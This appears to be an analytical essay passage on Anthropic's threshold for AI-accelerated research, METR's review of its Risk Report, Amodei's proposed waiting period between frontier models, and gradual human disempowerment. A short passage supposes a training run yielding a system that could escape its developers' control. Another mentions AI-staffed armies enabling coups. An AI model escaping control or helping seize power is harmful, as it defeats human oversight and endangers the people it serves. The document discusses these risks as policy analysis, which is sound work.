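Anthropic has defined something close to a fire alarm for AI that speeds up AI research. The company crosses its threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if it sees, or expects to see, AI abilities improving twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest pace they had reached over a span of at least three model generations before that help became significant. This second condition also requires that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the change and that even faster progress seems likely to follow.

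Anthropic explains with an example what "twice as fast" means. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. Twice the rate of progress packs two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

Doubling the productivity of every researcher would not necessarily be enough.

The definition is precise enough to be useful, but the evidence came late and was close to the threshold. METR had already criticized the previous Risk Report, from February 2026, for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR also found that the report's staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to be much use, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence.

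In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was significantly speeding up its progress, but not yet by a factor of two. Its private report gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. That is less than two, but readers of the public report could hardly have guessed how close it was. KSL reported METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

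METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. The company's position then changed within about two weeks, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, shows by comparing three versions of its prospectus:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might fail to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
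| November 2 | This had already happened in the past, and it might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic based the November 10 decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published its view that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

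It was sensible to let expectations count, because a benchmark score reflects research that a company finished months earlier, and waiting for scores to confirm an acceleration would use up much of the warning time. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts. The company has not disclosed which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and it removed forecasts of this kind from METR's published assessment.

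Anthropic did not have to stop when it crossed the threshold. Until February 2026, it had promised to stop training more capable models if their abilities outpaced its safety measures. It then dropped the pledge, partly because competitors might not stop, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work, use AI to search the records for threats, pursue ambitious security projects and test its models' behavior more systematically. If a Risk Report on models this capable leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must receive a nearly complete copy. Anthropic also promises to delay development where necessary if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

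This episode partly supports Yudkowsky. Anthropic had defined the warning sign in advance, yet experts still disagreed about whether it had appeared, and Zinner could find no announcement of the decision outside the filing. Cotra had concluded from METR's report four days earlier that the company seemed to have crossed the line already. But the written threshold forced Anthropic to take a position, and it let outsiders argue about something more specific than whether AI was getting dangerous. Rachel Steratore, one of the RAND researchers who proposed the triggers, now says it is time to prepare, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

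### Amodei's proposed wait

If safety work has started too late, developers can gain time by slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. In November he proposed a law to enforce this. It would require companies to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, not only before release. Regulators could block models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards, though he did not suggest specific limits.

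The part most relevant to a sudden takeoff is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to develop the next one. According to Diario TI, a qualified agency could extend the wait, and companies could use the new model for safety work in the meantime. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period lasts 14 days.

The effect of such a wait depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose the next model needs *m* months of research at the present pace, the new model would make research *s* times as fast, and the company has to wait *w* months before using it. Research continues at the old pace during the wait, so the total time is:

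*w* + (*m* − *w*) ÷ *s*

With six months of research to do, the results are:

| Wait | Research twice as fast | Research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 months | 0.6 months |
| 14 days | 3.2 months | 1.0 months |
| 60 days | 4.0 months | 2.4 months |
| 90 days | 4.5 months | 3.3 months |

At twice the speed, a 90-day wait delays the next model by about six weeks. At ten times the speed, the next model would otherwise take under three weeks, and the wait makes it take more than five times as long. The rule therefore slows companies relatively little while AI helps only moderately, and slows them most when the feedback loop is most dangerous. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* compares the 14-day version to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

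The wait also has to be long enough to be useful. METR spent 11 weeks gathering evidence at Anthropic, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day or 14-day one. Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a Risk Report, twice as long as its voluntary wait. A 14-day wait might be enough to run prepared tests, but inspectors who found an unfamiliar problem would have little time to understand it.

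A fixed wait is also a weak defense against a jump in capability during training. If one training run produced a system that could escape its developers' control, a rule about using it to build a successor would apply too late. Amodei's proposal for assessments at the start of training addresses this danger, but the assessors would have to predict the jump.

Some politicians think slowing down is not enough. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build such AI first and because he believes developers can make it safe. If developers can make superintelligent AI safe, a few extra months between models could be very valuable, but if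 Yampolskiy is right that they can't, delay would only postpone the failure.

### Dangers that arrive gradually

AI could also harm people permanently without any sudden change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people might lose control of their societies through a long series of small steps. None of these steps requires an AI to rebel or a single company to seize power.

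Their argument begins with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Laws and elections are part of the explanation, but companies also need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This need gives ordinary people influence even where their formal rights are weak, because they can strike, leave or refuse to obey. If AI could do all of these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to consider people's interests.

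States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. A government that funds itself by selling oil depends less on its citizens' work and taxes, and often gives them less say. General AI could make many more governments less dependent on their citizens in this way. Kinniment raised a similar concern in the interview with 張, that an army needing few or no people would make it easier for one person or organization to carry out a coup.

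The change need not make anyone poorer at first. In the earlier example of a slow takeoff, human output stayed at 100 while AI output tripled every year, so the human share of the economy fell from 99% to 50% after four years and 25% after five. Everyone might even become richer if the owners of AI shared some of the gains, but people's income would then depend more on the owners' generosity or on laws, and less on doing work that others need.

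The process could be hard to stop because each step benefits whoever takes it. A firm that replaces its managers with better AI takes customers from firms that don't. A government that relies on AI for military planning may feel safer than one that waits for human planners. These effects can reinforce one another. Companies that depend mostly on AI could use their profits to lobby for weaker rules. AI systems that produce most of the news and entertainment could make people more comfortable with the change.

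There are good objections to this. People could keep their votes and their property, and widely shared ownership of AI might leave them more powerful than before if the systems reliably did what their owners wanted. Governments have also restrained profitable technologies in the past. Kulveit and colleagues don't show that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, and oil states differ widely. Norway, for example, has remained a healthy democracy. But it already had strong institutions when it found oil, which suggests that the institutions a country builds before the money arrives matter.

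Tests of individual models are unlikely to detect this danger, because every model could pass while people steadily lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and government, and strengthening it where it is declining. Slow change would give researchers plenty of time to collect these measurements. But citizens can bargain most effectively for lasting rights and a share in the ownership of AI while companies and governments still need their work.
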